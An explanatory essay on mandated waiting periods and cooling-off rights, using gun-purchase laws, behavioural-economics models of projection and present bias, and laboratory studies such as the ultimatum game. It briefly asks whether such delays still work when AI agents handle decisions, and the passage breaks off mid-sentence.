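# Why mandated delays change decisions, and whether they still would when AI drafts or executes them

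## What a mandated delay is and how it could change a decision

A mandated delay is a rule that makes a person wait before making a choice or before receiving what they chose, or that gives them time afterwards to cancel. Governments mostly apply such rules to decisions that are costly or hard to reverse. Grossmann (2025), in *Paternalism and Deliberation*, lists gun purchases, abortion, sterilisation, marriage, divorce and adoption, along with consumer laws that let people undo large purchases. The person can still go ahead, but the hope is that the extra time will lead some people to choose differently and be better off for it. When Grossmann asked members of the public to set rules for a stranger playing a risky game, they expected the average player to take less risk after a day to think, though their expectation is not evidence that delay works.

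### A quarrel and a handgun

A waiting period is a required interval before a person may make a choice or receive what they chose. In Maine, the Legislature has barred sellers from knowingly delivering a firearm sooner than 72 hours after the agreement to buy it. This could affect a man who quarrels with his brother on a Saturday morning, drives to a gun shop and asks for a handgun. The federal background check normally takes minutes, according to *Firearm injury hospitalizations and handgun purchaser licensing laws*, so in a state without a waiting period he could usually leave with the gun. Elsewhere in the United States, waiting periods run from 3 to 14 days, according to *Trends and Disparities in Non-fatal Firearm Injuries among Working-Age Adults*. The gun-control group Everytown lists 13 states that have one on its page *Waiting Periods*.

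Suppose the man never collects the gun. At least five things could explain that.

His anger may have gone. Loewenstein (1996), in *Out of Control*, groups anger with hunger, pain, craving and sexual desire as "visceral factors". They feel good or bad in themselves (mostly bad), and they change what a person wants. Hunger makes food more attractive, and anger makes aggression more attractive. Strong ones narrow attention to whatever would relieve them, to the present, and to oneself. They also subside. Loewenstein thinks high-pressure salespeople know this, which is why they say that another buyer is about to take the car or that the deal on the stereo ends today. A waiting period does the opposite, by putting off the decision until the feeling has had time to subside. But Loewenstein also observes that a person can revive an emotion such as anger by recalling the insult, so if the man with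 the brother broods for three days, he may stay angry.

Or perhaps the appeal was having the gun *today*. Present bias is the tendency to give what happens now extra weight compared with any later date. It leads people to plan to save next month and then spend when the month arrives. If the gun can't arrive before Tuesday, buying it on Saturday brings no immediate reward, so the extra weight no longer affects the choice.

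He may also not have bothered to drive back. The time, travel, attention and paperwork that a delay rule adds are its hassle cost. Townhall's *Ninth Circuit Court Just Upheld of These Ridiculous Gun Laws* (2026) describes, from the plaintiffs' side, a lawsuit over Hawaii's gun rules in which gun owners complained that they had lost work time taking a firearm to a police station for inspection. The judges in the majority thought the burden modest. A hassle cost, modest or not, can affect a decision without improving anyone's judgement. It can put off a buyer who has considered the purchase for a year as easily as one who has considered it for an hour. Grossmann makes the related point that waiting periods in general burden everyone who wants to act, however carefully they have already thought.

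New events or information during a delay can also change the decision. Rhode Island's attorney general, Peter Neronha, told Fortune (2022) that a wait gives circumstances a chance to change before a would-be attacker has the gun. The brother might apologise, or their sister might explain what he had meant. A longer wait also gives the police time to finish a check or to notice that the buyer is acting for someone whom the law bars from owning a gun. But Sam Paredes of Gun Owners of California objected, also to Fortune, that a wait holds up people who need a gun to protect themselves. Someone under threat may be attacked before the wait ends.

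Finally, he may have thought it over. Deliberation here means thinking about a known choice without new facts from outside. He pictured his brother's face on Saturday, and by Monday he has pictured the trial. In ordinary life, deliberation is very hard to distinguish from learning something new, because people who are thinking something over also talk to their friends. For one experiment in *Waiting to Choose*, Imas, Kuhn and Mironova (2016) used a laboratory where participants could not communicate with others during the wait, so outside information could not explain a change in their choices.

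Real laws combine these mechanisms. Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, who study gun waiting periods, name three ways a wait might reduce violence: the visceral state passes, the window of opportunity closes, or the delay deters people whose motives are malevolent but temporary. The second requires no change of mind. If the brother has flown home by Tuesday, the man may be just as angry when he collects his gun but no longer able to shoot him. So a fall in deaths after such a law would not by itself show that buyers had made better decisions. Much of the evidence on delay rules comes from natural experiments, which compare people or places affected by a law or event with those that were not. These usually measure the combined effect of all the mechanisms.

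A wait can also be too short to outlast the motive. Maine passed its 72-hour waiting period after a man killed 18 people in Lewiston on October 25, 2023, with a gun he had bought on July 6. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Second Amendment Roundup* (2026), a legal commentary hostile to waiting periods, points out that a 72-hour delay would not have changed that timeline, and this seems right. The law may still help in other cases, but they would have to be more like the quarrel.

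The mechanism a state relies on has also become a legal matter. New Mexico's governor's office defended the state's seven-day wait as a remedy for "checks that don't finish in time and purchases made in a moment of crisis", in a statement quoted in KANW's *Federal judge rules against New Mexico’s 7-day waiting period for gun purchases* (2026). The first mechanism gives officials information, and the second gives buyers time to cool off. The Volokh Conspiracy's commentator would allow the first, because the wait serves a requirement such as a background check, but would reject waiting for its own sake. In April 2026 the First Circuit let Maine enforce its waiting-period law, in conflict with an earlier Tenth Circuit ruling on New Mexico's, and the Supreme Court then declined to review the Maine case, according to *Supreme Court Turns Away Challenge to Maine's Waiting Period Law* (Edwards,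 2026), written for a gun-rights outlet. A month later, *New Mexico's Gun Waiting Period Gets Shut Down in Federal Court* (Edwards, 2026) reported that a federal court had halted the New Mexico wait.

### Where the wait falls

The man in Maine has already agreed to buy when his wait begins. Other rules place the wait before the choice, or let the choice take effect and then give the person time to reverse it. The placement matters a good deal because it determines what happens to a person who does nothing, as busy or forgetful people tend to do.

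Grossmann's game shows two of the possibilities side by side. A player faces 25 boxes, each worth $20, and may open as many as he likes, but one box, chosen at random, contains a "curveball" that wipes out all his winnings. In a version called Delay, the player learns the rules on one day and opens boxes on the next. In Undo, he decides straight away and may revise the decision a day later. (There is also a plain version, Once, in which he decides on the spot and that is that.)

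A mandated delay makes people wait between learning of a choice and making it. Under laws of this kind, if people do nothing, their situation stays the same. For example, a couple who must wait before they may marry, and who let the matter drop, stay unmarried.

The wait for a gun usually falls between choosing it and receiving it. What happens if a person does nothing after such a wait depends on how delivery works. A gun buyer who doesn't go back to the shop gets no gun. Townhall reports that a handgun permit in Hawaii also expires if the holder does not use it within 30 days, and that two Honolulu gun owners who missed the date had to begin the process again. An American tax refund, which Imas and colleagues use as an example, also arrives after a wait, typically about three weeks from filing, but the recipient gets the money without doing anything more. Inaction by officials can have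 a default result too, since a gun sale may go ahead if the federal background check is still unfinished after three business days.

Undo corresponds to a cooling-off right, which is a right to cancel for a fixed time after a binding choice. Doing nothing leaves the choice standing. New Mexico's waiting period for guns is also called a "cooling off" period, but inertia has the opposite effect there. A forgetful gun buyer ends up without a gun, whereas a forgetful customer who has signed for a fitted kitchen ends up with the kitchen. Hassle likewise discourages purchases under a waiting period but discourages cancellations under a cooling-off right, because a kitchen buyer who has calmed down still has to send a letter to cancel.

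Experiments and laws can place the delay at different points. Imas and colleagues define a waiting period as a gap between getting the information and making the choice, but they motivate their work partly with gun laws, where the gap comes after the purchase. The difference may be small, because a gun buyer can still decide not to come back for the gun. But someone who has signed and paid may feel that the question is settled, unlike someone who has only heard about an option and hasn't committed to it.

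### Hot states, cold states and the pull of now

A person in a hot state feels a strong drive or emotion, such as anger, craving, fear or pain, and a person in a cold state does not. The hot-cold empathy gap occurs when someone in either state misjudges what they would want or do in the other.

People in a calm, "cold" state underestimate how much a "hot" state, such as pain or fear, will change their choices. Loewenstein describes a study in which Christensen-Szalanski asked pregnant women whether they wanted anaesthesia during childbirth. A majority said they did not. Most of them changed their minds once they were in labour and in pain, including women who had given birth before. In another experiment, people read about Stanley Milgram's studies, where most participants obeyed an order to give what they believed were powerful electric shocks. Most of the readers thought they would have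 refused.

People in a "hot" state, such as hunger or anger, treat the feeling of the moment as a lasting preference. Hungry shoppers buy too many groceries. Someone ill on Monday cancels Thursday's appointments and is well by Tuesday. Loewenstein suspects that a wronged person who cannot take revenge now would plan it for later, even while knowing that the anger will pass. He thinks this error is probably weaker than the one calm people make when they predict how they will behave in a hot state. He calls all seven of his claims "propositions" to mark them as tentative. Economists formalize the error as projection bias, in which people predict that their future tastes will be closer to their present ones than they turn out to be.

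Both directions of the error apply to the man at the gun shop. On Saturday he feels sure that he will want the gun on Tuesday, and a waiting period tests this by making him wait until then. The cold-to-hot error helps to explain why a legislature might require the wait rather than offer it as an option. Loewenstein notes that people who fail to foresee their own future behaviour are less likely to guard against it. A calm man who underrates his temper will see no reason to sign up for a voluntary delay. The same error also limits what a mandatory delay can do, because a man can buy a gun calmly, wait calmly and still have it in a drawer during his next quarrel.

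Present bias looks similar to the empathy gap from outside, and either can end in regret. But the empathy gap is an error about how one's tastes will change, while present bias is extra weight given to the present. Present bias could affect someone who predicts their own tastes perfectly, and a man who gives today no special weight could still mistake Saturday's rage for a settled wish.

Loewenstein separates the effect of appetite from the preference for sooner rewards because timing explains too little in some situations. Christensen-Szalanski had attributed his own results to discounting, which means giving less weight to later events. If discounting were the cause, some of the women should have changed their minds as the date drew near, but none did until labour started. Cookie shops pump the smell of baking into shopping malls, and people buy, even though the smell doesn't make the cookie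 available any sooner. In Walter Mischel's experiments, children could have a better prize if they waited for it, and seeing that prize made waiting harder. The effect makes sense if the sight of the prize stirs up appetite, but a preference for sooner rewards alone wouldn't predict it.

The distinction affects how long a wait should be and where to put it. A wait meant to let anger subside has to last as long as that takes. For present bias, a very short wait might be enough, since Imas and colleagues cite research in which the pull of "now" operates over about ten minutes for things people consume. But they also point out that the usual models of discounting, including present bias, predict no effect when a wait merely postpones the choice, because the reward is immediate again once the wait ends.

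### When software does the deciding

So far the decider has been a person who gets angry, prefers today to tomorrow, dislikes errands, hears from his sister and lies awake thinking. Some decisions are now made partly or entirely by AI. A language model is an AI system that produces text by predicting what comes next. Its context is the text available to it when it produces an answer, which may include a user's messages, documents and instructions. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it act as well as write, so it can fill in the form, pay the deposit or book the collection.

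If the man in Maine has an agent handle his paperwork, a second form may take the agent almost no effort, so the part of the rule that worked through hassle is weaker. If nobody runs the model or adds to its context between Saturday and Tuesday, it does no thinking in that time and starts on Tuesday with the same text it had on Saturday, including the furious messages the man wrote before he cooled down. Experiments would be needed to find out whether a model reading those messages is in anything like a hot state, and whether it favours immediate rewards. A delay might still work very well if somebody uses the three days to find out what the brother had meant. But a rule justified by a single mechanism may fail when the decider lacks whatever that mechanism acts on, and a legislature that never had to specify the mechanism may not notice.

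## What theory predicts a wait will do

The man at the gun shop might end up without a gun for any of five reasons. Economists have modeled four of them, and a few made-up numbers are enough to show when a wait should change a choice and when it shouldn't. The numbers stand for utility, meaning how good or bad something is for the person who experiences it, including what she gives up by paying. The standard model of impatience gives little support to a rule that only makes people wait, even though impatience seems like the obvious reason to have one.

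### Buying in a hot state

Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2003), in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, start from the observation that people usually know which way their tastes will change but underestimate how far. A man who has just had lunch knows that he'll want dinner, but he may still buy too little for it. They write u(c, s) for the utility of consuming c in state s, where the state is whatever shapes the person's tastes at that moment, such as hunger, mood or a habit. Someone who is now in state s′ and tries to predict how she'll feel about c in a future state s arrives at

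predicted utility = (1 − α) × u(c, s) + α × u(c, s′)

The number α lies between 0 and 1. At 0 she predicts correctly, and at 1 she assumes she'll always feel as she does now.

Suppose a woman comes out of a concert and passes a shop that sells drum kits. In her present excitement a kit is worth 100 to her. In the mood she'll be in once she owns it, it is worth 40, and the price is 60. If her α is 0.5, she predicts 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 100 = 70, buys the drums, and ends up 20 worse off. If she has to wait a week and has calmed down by then, both parts of the formula use the calm value. She predicts 40 and keeps her money. (With an α below one third she would have walked past the shop even on the night of the concert.)

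The wait helped because she would have been calm while she owned the drums. But a wait can hurt a man who wants an air conditioner during a heatwave, because he would be using it in hot weather. Say it is worth 100 to him in hot weather and 40 in cool weather, and costs 80. In July he correctly predicts that it will be worth 100 on the hot days ahead, and buys it. If a rule delays his decision until a cool week in September, he predicts it will be worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 40 = 70 next summer. That is less than the price, so he turns down something that would be worth 100 to him. Someone who wanted a gun for protection could make the same mistake if they stopped feeling afraid during the wait but were no safer.

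Waiting also does nothing if the person's state stays the same. Loewenstein and colleagues apply their model to addiction, where tastes change over months or years. They cite a finding that among high school students who smoked less than a cigarette a day, only 15 percent predicted that they might be smoking in five years, but 42 percent were. After a three-day wait before the first packet, such a student would still be unaddicted, and so no better at imagining addiction.

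The formula uses one α for every state, so it can't represent people who predict worse when calm than when worked up. Loewenstein suspected in his earlier paper that calm people do make the larger error. If he is right, an α estimated from calm people's mistakes will overstate the error of a worked-up buyer, and therefore how much of it a wait can correct.

Most shoppers get more than one chance to buy, and this makes the problem worse. Loewenstein and colleagues model a durable good that lasts D days, costs P, and has a daily value that goes up and down around an average m. It is worth buying if D × m exceeds P. On a day when its value happens to be v, though, a person with projection bias sees a net gain of

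D × m + α × D × (v − m) − P

The middle term is the error. It is positive on days when the buyer feels enthusiastic and negative on days when she doesn't, so with a single chance to buy, she may either buy when she shouldn't or pass when she should buy. With repeated chances, she is more likely to err by buying, because she can reverse a decision not to buy by coming back tomorrow, but a purchase is final.

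Suppose the good gives ten days of use worth 5 a day on average and costs 60, so that she would lose 10 by buying it. With α at 0.5, she'll buy on any day when that day's use is worth at least 7 to her. If one day in ten is like that and she passes the shop every day, she has about a 96 percent chance of buying it within thirty days. If she must come back the next day to confirm, she needs two enthusiastic days in a row, and the chance over the same thirty days falls to just under a quarter, assuming each day's mood is independent of the last. But real moods often last longer than a day, and someone who is still excited on the second day will confirm.

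People seem to know about this error in general but still make it in particular cases. Loewenstein and colleagues mention the advice never to shop on an empty stomach and suggest that people might make a rule never to buy a car on the first visit to a dealer, both of which are voluntary waiting periods.

### How the seller responds

Loewenstein and colleagues also suggest that a cooling-off law could change how sellers behave, as well as help buyers who have calmed down. If returns cost sellers money, they have less reason to stir up enthusiasm that won't last the week. But people tend to value things more once they own them, and they don't foresee this. A buyer may therefore take the drums home because she can return them, and then find that she no longer wants to.

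The seller can also change his price. *Model-based Evaluation of Cooling-Off Policies* (Michel and Stenzel, 2019) compares a mandatory wait, after which the buyer must confirm the purchase, with a right to return the product. It models one seller and customers who may have projection bias and whose enthusiasm can change between buying the product and using it. In this model, neither rule is better for consumers in general, and neither is sure to help them.

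The drum kit shows how a wait can act by changing the price. Suppose the shop has 100 customers, 70 of whom, drawn at random each day, are excited, and that kits cost the seller nothing. A kit will be worth 82 to the average customer when it arrives (0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 40). With α at 0.5, an excited customer predicts 91, halfway between 82 and 100, and an unexcited one predicts 61. The seller can charge 91 and sell to the 70 excited customers for a total of 6,370, or charge 61 and sell to everybody for 6,100. So he charges 91, and on average his customers pay 9 more than the kit is worth to them.

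Now the law makes customers confirm on another day. At a price of 91, only the customers who are excited on both days confirm, about 49, and the shop takes in 4,459. It does better to charge 61 and sell to everyone. Each customer is then 21 better off on average, although nobody has changed her mind. The shop also sells more drum kits than before, so a study that counted purchases would find that the wait had increased them.

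With a right to return, the customer decides after she knows how much she'll enjoy the kit, so she never keeps one she regrets. A waiting period can't guarantee this, because she is still predicting her enjoyment when she confirms. But the seller can respond to the return right by raising his price to 100 and selling only to people who are still excited when the kit arrives. They don't regret keeping it, but they gain nothing from the purchase because the price equals the kit's full value to them.

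### Eighty now or a hundred later

Loewenstein and colleagues think projection bias is the more likely explanation when someone buys something that lasts, since most of the enjoyment comes later. Present bias fits potato chips better, because each bag gives a small pleasure now and the harm builds up over hundreds of bags.

Laibson (1997), in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*, and O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999), in *Doing It Now or Later*, describe present bias with the same formula, which Phelps and Pollak had first used in 1968 to model how much one generation cares about the next. If u₀ is utility now, u₁ utility in the next period and so on, the person acts to maximize

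u₀ + β × (δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …)

Here δ is ordinary impatience, a steady discount for each further period of delay, and β is an extra discount on everything that isn't happening now. At β = 1 there is no present bias. When β is below 1, people discount tomorrow relative to today more steeply than they discount the day after relative to tomorrow. Once tomorrow arrives, the steeper discount applies to the day after. O'Donoghue and Rabin give the example of choosing between seven hours of unpleasant work on April 1 and eight hours on April 15. They think virtually everyone would choose the seven hours if asked in February, but on April 1 most people would be inclined to put the work off.

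Suppose β = 0.7 and δ = 1, so that δ has no effect. A woman can have something worth 80 to her today or something worth 100 in a week. (These must be pleasures she experiences when they arrive, since she need not spend money on the day she gets it.) The later one counts for 0.7 × 100 = 70, so she takes the 80.

If she could commit herself a week in advance, she would choose the 100 instead. Both rewards would then lie in the future, so she would value the 80 at 0.7 × 80 = 56 and the 100 at 70.

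Now suppose the law makes her wait a week before she chooses, with both rewards moved back by a week. After the week, the 80 is available immediately and the 100 is again a week away. She compares 80 with 70 and takes the 80. Imas and colleagues point out that, in this model, a wait without commitment, however long, does not cure present bias.

She might commit herself mentally, by deciding during the wait to hold out for the 100 and then refusing to reconsider. O'Donoghue and Rabin distinguish sophisticated people, who foresee their own present bias, from naive people, who expect to behave well in future. Only a sophisticated person would see any need to bind herself. But foresight can also make things worse, as another of their examples shows. Someone has a coupon for one film, to use on one of the next four Saturdays, and the films get better each week, with values of 3, 5, 8 and 13. Let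 β be one half. The naive person intends to see the last film but gives in on the third Saturday, because 8 today beats half of 13. The sophisticated person foresees that she would give in on the third Saturday, so on the second she would compare 5 with half of 8 and take the 5. She foresees that too, so on the first Saturday she compares 3 with half of 5 and uses her coupon on the worst film.

If the cinema refused the coupon until the fourth Saturday, both of them would see the best film. This waiting period overcomes present bias because it takes the earlier rewards away. A wait that moves both rewards back by a week achieves nothing. A real rule resembles the cinema's only if the tempting option is gone when the wait ends.

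### Waiting for delivery

A wait between choosing and receiving comes closer to commitment. If everything the woman can order takes at least a week to arrive, she is choosing between 56 and 70 when she places the order, and she picks the better reward without anyone having to bind her. Laibson builds on this idea with a model in which consumers hold some savings they can spend at once and some in an asset they must start selling one period before the cash arrives. They can't use the asset for immediate spending, but the commitment is only partial because they can still spend all their other savings.

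A wait also protects people only if there is no quicker route to the money. In Laibson's model, a loan against the asset also takes a period to arrive, and an instant loan would undo the protection. He suggests that financial innovation may leave people worse off by making their savings too easy to reach. Imas and colleagues mention a small example in which Walmart and the tax preparer Jackson Hewitt offered customers their tax refund immediately, on a gift card, through a free loan. The refund itself still took weeks to arrive, but customers no longer had to wait for the money.

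A sophisticated person might prefer to commit herself, for instance by signing a contract that fines her if she fails to save. Laibson points out that American courts generally won't enforce such a contract. They make people who break contracts compensate the other side for its losses, and a friend who agreed to hold her to her savings plan loses nothing when she breaks it. This is one modest argument for having the law impose the delay, because private contracts can't easily supply it.

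The delivery wait has to be long enough that the person no longer treats the reward as coming "now". For things people consume, that may take only ten minutes or so. *Temptation* (2024), which measures present bias with tedious tasks, cites work by Augenblick in which the bias on similar tasks shrank quickly within three days, and a two-day gap captured most of it. If purchases resemble those tasks, Maine's 72-hour wait would reduce present bias nearly as much as a two-week wait would, though a grudge might well outlast the 72 hours.

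### The trip back to the shop

β also accounts for the effect of hassle. Suppose that going back to collect something takes effort worth 8 today and brings a benefit worth 10 later. Someone without present bias gains 2 by going, so she goes. Someone with β = 0.7 values the benefit at only 7, so she stays home. A week earlier, when both the trip and the benefit were in the future, she would have valued the errand at 0.7 × (10 − 8) = 1.4 and intended to go.

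She would have gained, but a rule that works through hassle stops her. It lets through anyone who wants the thing badly enough, including a man who wants it out of rage. With the same β, he makes the trip as long as he expects a benefit above about 11.4. So when purchases fall after a waiting period is introduced, some of the missing buyers may be people like her.

If she doesn't have to go on a particular day, she may put the errand off again and again. O'Donoghue and Rabin show this with the same four films and the same β of one half, but now the person must give up one Saturday to write a report. Each time a naive person puts it off, she believes she will write it the next Saturday. In the first week she goes to the film, because missing one worth 3 today seems worse than missing one worth 5 next week, which counts for 2.5. In the second week she compares 5 with half of 8, and in the third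 8 with half of 13, so she delays both times. She ends up writing the report on the last Saturday and missing the best film.

*From Time-inconsistency to Time-consistency for Optimal Stopping Problems*, a 2024 paper on when people act and when they hold off, gives a general condition. Let the task cost c on the day she does it, and let its later reward shrink by k for every day she delays. According to *From Time-inconsistency to Time-consistency for Optimal Stopping Problems* (2024), a naive person puts the task off every time until the deadline if

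(1 − β) × c > β × k

The left side is what she seems to save by putting off the effort for a day. The right side is what she loses by waiting that day, discounted because she'll feel the loss later. With β at 0.7 and an effort of 8, she delays whenever she would lose less than about 3.4 by waiting a day.

This can leave a cooling-off right unused. Suppose the customer who signed for a fitted kitchen has fourteen days to cancel. Cancelling would be worth 20 to her on the first day and 1 less on each day after that, and the effort of writing the letter offsets 8 of that. On the first day, writing immediately is worth 0.7 × 20 − 8 = 6 to her, while writing the next day is worth 0.7 × (19 − 8) = 7.7, so she puts it off. The same reasoning applies the next day. By the tenth day the benefit has fallen to 11, which she values at 0.7 × 11 = 7.7, less than the 8 for effort. She still plans to write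 the next day, but she never does.

If the law had given her nine days or fewer, she would have written to cancel on the last day, because she could not have put it off any longer. In this example, a longer right to cancel leads to fewer cancellations. If she lost nothing by waiting, she would cancel on the last day even with the full fortnight, provided she remembered. Still, giving people enough time to cool off conflicts with making the period short enough that they don't keep putting off the decision.

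A sophisticated customer would do better. She would know that if she didn't write the letter on the first day, she wouldn't write it until the fifth, so she would write it at once. But when Cerrone and Lades (2017), in *Sophisticated and naïve procrastination*, sorted participants into the two types and had them do a task on one of three dates, the sophisticated ones did it significantly later than the naive ones, the opposite of what the model predicts. A single experiment doesn't refute the model, but it's a reason not to assume that people who know they procrastinate will cancel in time.

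### Waiting for news

A wait can also help someone with steady tastes and no present bias, if they learn something while waiting. Suppose a man is about to buy a house. There is a 60 percent chance that it's sound, in which case buying is worth 100 to him, and a 40 percent chance that the foundations are bad, in which case it's worth −120. Buying now has an expected value of 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 120 = 12, so it is marginally worthwhile.

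If he pays 10 to wait for a survey that will show whether the house is sound, he buys only if it is. Waiting is then worth 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50. If he waits and learns nothing, he faces the same bet as before but has spent 10, so waiting is worth only 2.

The information is worth 48 because it spares him a 40 percent chance of losing 120. If the news might not arrive during the wait, waiting still beats buying now as long as the chance of hearing in time is above roughly one in five, since 48 multiplied by that chance has to cover the cost of 10. The news also has to be able to change his decision. If a house with bad foundations were still worth 20 to him, he would buy it whatever the survey found, and the survey would only delay him.

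Since 50 is much more than 12, a man who understood his position would wait without a law requiring it. A mandate therefore needs another reason. He may not realize that there is anything to learn, or the wait may let someone else learn something, as when the police finish a background check.

Waiting is valuable here because he can still buy the house next month, but he can't easily undo a purchase. If he had a right to cancel, he could sign today and withdraw for free when the survey is bad. He would then expect 60, compared with 50 from waiting first. Even if withdrawing takes a letter that costs 8, he would expect 60 − 0.4 × 8 = 56.8, provided he writes it. A right to cancel loses this advantage when the harm comes before the news does, or when cancelling can't repair the harm, as with a shooting.

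Thinking a choice over without new facts has value only if the buyer had got something wrong that he could correct by himself. If he had already worked out the odds and his own feelings correctly, more thought is worth nothing and he has wasted 10, as with the wait that reveals nothing. Imas and colleagues suppose that people's first picture of later outcomes is noisy and that thinking makes it more precise. In their experiments, they test this account against the prediction that a wait leaves the choice unchanged.

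### What each design should do

The predictions depend heavily on where the wait falls.

| Mechanism | Wait, then choose | Choose, then wait to receive | Choose now, with a right to cancel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot state and projection bias | Fewer hot choices, if the feeling fades in time. Calm people may refuse things they will need in a hot state. | The same, if the person must confirm or collect. With automatic delivery the hot choice stands. | The person can cancel once calm, but may have become attached to the purchase. |
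| Present bias | No change, unless the early reward disappears or the person commits during the wait. | More patient choices, if no loan or other route brings the reward sooner. | The immediate reward is as tempting as before, and a naive person may keep putting off the cancellation. |
| Hassle | Fewer people come back to choose, including some who would gain. | Fewer people collect, including some who would gain. | Fewer people cancel, including some who would gain. |
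| New information | The person can avoid a bad choice, but pays the cost of waiting. | News helps only if the person can still withdraw. | The person can start at once and cancel on bad news, if cancelling undoes the harm. |
| Deliberation | Better choices, if the person's first judgement was wrong in a way that thought can correct. | The same, if the person still treats the question as open and can withdraw. | The same, if the person reconsiders and then makes the effort to cancel. |

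## Laboratory evidence on hot states and how they cool

A wait can improve a decision made in a hot state only if people in that state misjudge what they will want later, and the state passes before the wait ends. Psychologists and economists have tested both conditions with hungry, tired, craving or insulted volunteers. The results on misjudgement are fairly consistent, but many of them concern calm people misjudging hot states, whereas a waiting period depends on people in hot states misjudging what they will want once calm. Much of the evidence on cooling comes from experiments with a bargaining game, and their results conflict. A ten-minute delay made a very large difference in one experiment, while a full day made almost none in part of another.

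### Hunger, craving and fatigue

Loewenstein and colleagues cite a snack experiment as part of their evidence for projection bias. Read and van Leeuwen (1998) asked office workers to choose a snack for delivery a week later. They approached some workers just after lunch and others late in the afternoon, when most people are hungry, and varied which of those times the snack would arrive. Among workers who expected the snack in the late afternoon, 78 percent of the hungry ones chose something unhealthy, compared with 56 percent of those who had just eaten. Among workers who expected it after lunch, the figures were 42 and 26 percent.

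The workers evidently knew that they would want different food at different times of day, but their hunger when they chose still affected what they ordered for the following week. The gap between 42 and 26 percent is the one that matters for a waiting period, because it comes from hungry people choosing for a time when they would be full. If they had waited until after lunch to choose, perhaps 16 in 100 would have chosen differently.

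If we treat these percentages as the utilities in the projection-bias formula, which may not be valid, α is about 0.3 for the hungry workers and 0.4 for the full ones. That fits Loewenstein's suspicion that calm people make the larger error, but a difference this small could be due to chance.

The best-known experiment on craving tests only the error people make when calm. In *Exploring the Cold-to-Hot Empathy Gap in Smokers* (2008), a team led by Michael Sayette, a psychologist at the University of Pittsburgh, divided 98 smokers into three groups. All smoked at least ten cigarettes a day and had no interest in quitting, according to Cancer Research UK's *Smokers underestimate nicotine cravings* (2008). One group came to a first session after 12 hours without smoking, which the researchers checked with a breath test. These smokers then had to light a cigarette without smoking it. Another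 group could smoke right up to the start of the first session. Both groups predicted how much they would value smoking at a second session, when they would be craving. The third group attended only a craving session and made no prediction.

The smokers who made their predictions while calm set the value too low, unlike those who made them while craving. Sayette's explanation in *Trouble Quitting?*, a University of Pittsburgh press release, is that smokers who aren't craving fail to appreciate how powerful their cravings will be. Most people are calm when they decide to quit, so quitting may be harder than they expect.

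A wait would have made these predictions worse, because the craving smokers would have had time to calm down. The experiment also did not test whether craving smokers could predict how much they would want a cigarette once the craving had gone, so it doesn't show whether a craving buyer overestimates how long she will want something. *fMRI evidence of a hot-cold empathy gap* lists results similar to the calm smokers' error for thirst, embarrassing performances such as miming in public, and heroin addicts.

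Craving does not reliably make people impatient about everything, which supports Loewenstein's decision to keep appetite and impatience apart. If it did, present bias would explain the smokers' behaviour without any empathy gap. Researchers have tested this by offering deprived smokers a choice between a smaller sum soon and a larger one later. *Deprivation Has Inconsistent Effects on Delay Discounting*, a review of this work, found no consistent pattern. In one of the experiments it covers, Yi and Landes studied 28 smokers who had gone 24 hours without a cigarette. Deprivation made them more impatient about imaginary money, but not about money they had a chance of receiving. The real payments were also never more than six months away, while the imaginary ones could be ten years off.

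Craving may also make a wait feel longer. Sayette, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005), in *Effects of Smoking Urge on Temporal Cognition*, told smokers that they could smoke in two and a half minutes and then tested their sense of time. Smokers with a strong urge reported that 45 seconds passed significantly more slowly than smokers with a weak urge did. A result about 45 seconds is weak evidence about 72 hours, but a mandatory wait may feel most burdensome to the people it is meant for.

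Calm people also misread choices that they or others have already made. In *Visceral Drives in Retrospect* (2006), Nordgren and colleagues asked people to explain past behaviour. Tired people attributed it mainly to physical states such as tiredness, while rested people underestimated the influence of those states and gave other reasons. Asking participants to correct for their current state did not help.

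If the same is true of shopping, cooling-off rights may be less effective. The woman who bought the drum kit after a concert has to decide a few days later whether to return it. Once calm, she may forget how excited she was and conclude that she must really have wanted the drums. The failed instructions also suggest that warning people about hot states would be a poor substitute for making them wait, although Nordgren and colleagues studied explanations, not purchases.

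### Two euros out of ten

To test whether time cools anger, experimenters need something that angers people and a choice that the anger affects. Many use the ultimatum game, in which one player, the proposer, decides how to split 10 euros with a stranger, the responder. If the responder accepts, both keep their shares. If she rejects, neither gets anything. A responder who rejects an offer of 2 euros gives up that money and costs the proposer 8 euros.

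According to the textbook chapter *Some Classic Games of Iterated Dominance*, most proposers offer between 40 and 50 percent of the total, and responders reject offers below about a fifth of it roughly half the time. A responder who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero.

The game is a good test of cooling only if anger causes a fair share of the rejections. Rejections made out of revenge should become less common as anger fades. But a responder might also reject an 8:2 split because she has a settled view that it is unfair and that nobody should profit from proposing it, and there is no reason to expect that view to fade overnight.

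There is some evidence that anger makes people more likely to reject unfair offers. In Petit (2009), *Emotions et décision économique dans le jeu de l'ultimatum*, people watched short film clips before playing the ultimatum game. Those who saw clips that provoked anger or indignation rejected significantly more unfair offers than those who saw joyful ones. The joyful clips may account for some of the difference, since people in a good mood may be more forgiving.

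*Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers* argues that people reject unfair offers because of a preference about fairness more than because of emotion. The study recorded brain and facial muscle activity while people responded to offers, and it included a variant in which the proposer keeps his share even if the responder rejects. Responders found rejecting much less attractive in that variant, and the paper takes this as a sign that they act on a preference about fairness. But an angry responder who wants to hurt the proposer also has no reason to reject when rejecting doesn't hurt him, so the result seems compatible with both explanations.

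### Ten minutes in Maastricht and a day online

Grimm and Mengel (2010), in *Let me sleep on it*, ran the ultimatum game with 168 students at Maastricht University. Some responders could decide as soon as they saw the offer, while others first spent about ten minutes on a questionnaire. Nobody who could answer at once accepted an offer of 1 euro, but 66 percent accepted it after the questionnaire. Acceptance of 2 euros rose from 16 to 75 percent. The delay made no significant difference to acceptance of higher offers.

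The students could not talk to one another, so outside news is unlikely to explain the differences. These percentages describe very few people, because each version had 42 responders and only some of them received an offer as low as 1 or 2 euros. The differences are statistically significant, but their exact size is uncertain.

It is also unclear whether the responders who waited made better decisions. They earned slightly more on average, but the difference wasn't significant. Waiting more clearly benefited stingy proposers, who would have done best by offering 1 euro to someone who had to wait and 5 euros to someone who didn't. Grimm and Mengel mention that public administrations often announce bad news on Friday afternoons, when nobody can react until Monday. They also ask whether the immediate or the delayed choice shows what a responder really prefers, but they can't tell from their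 experiment.

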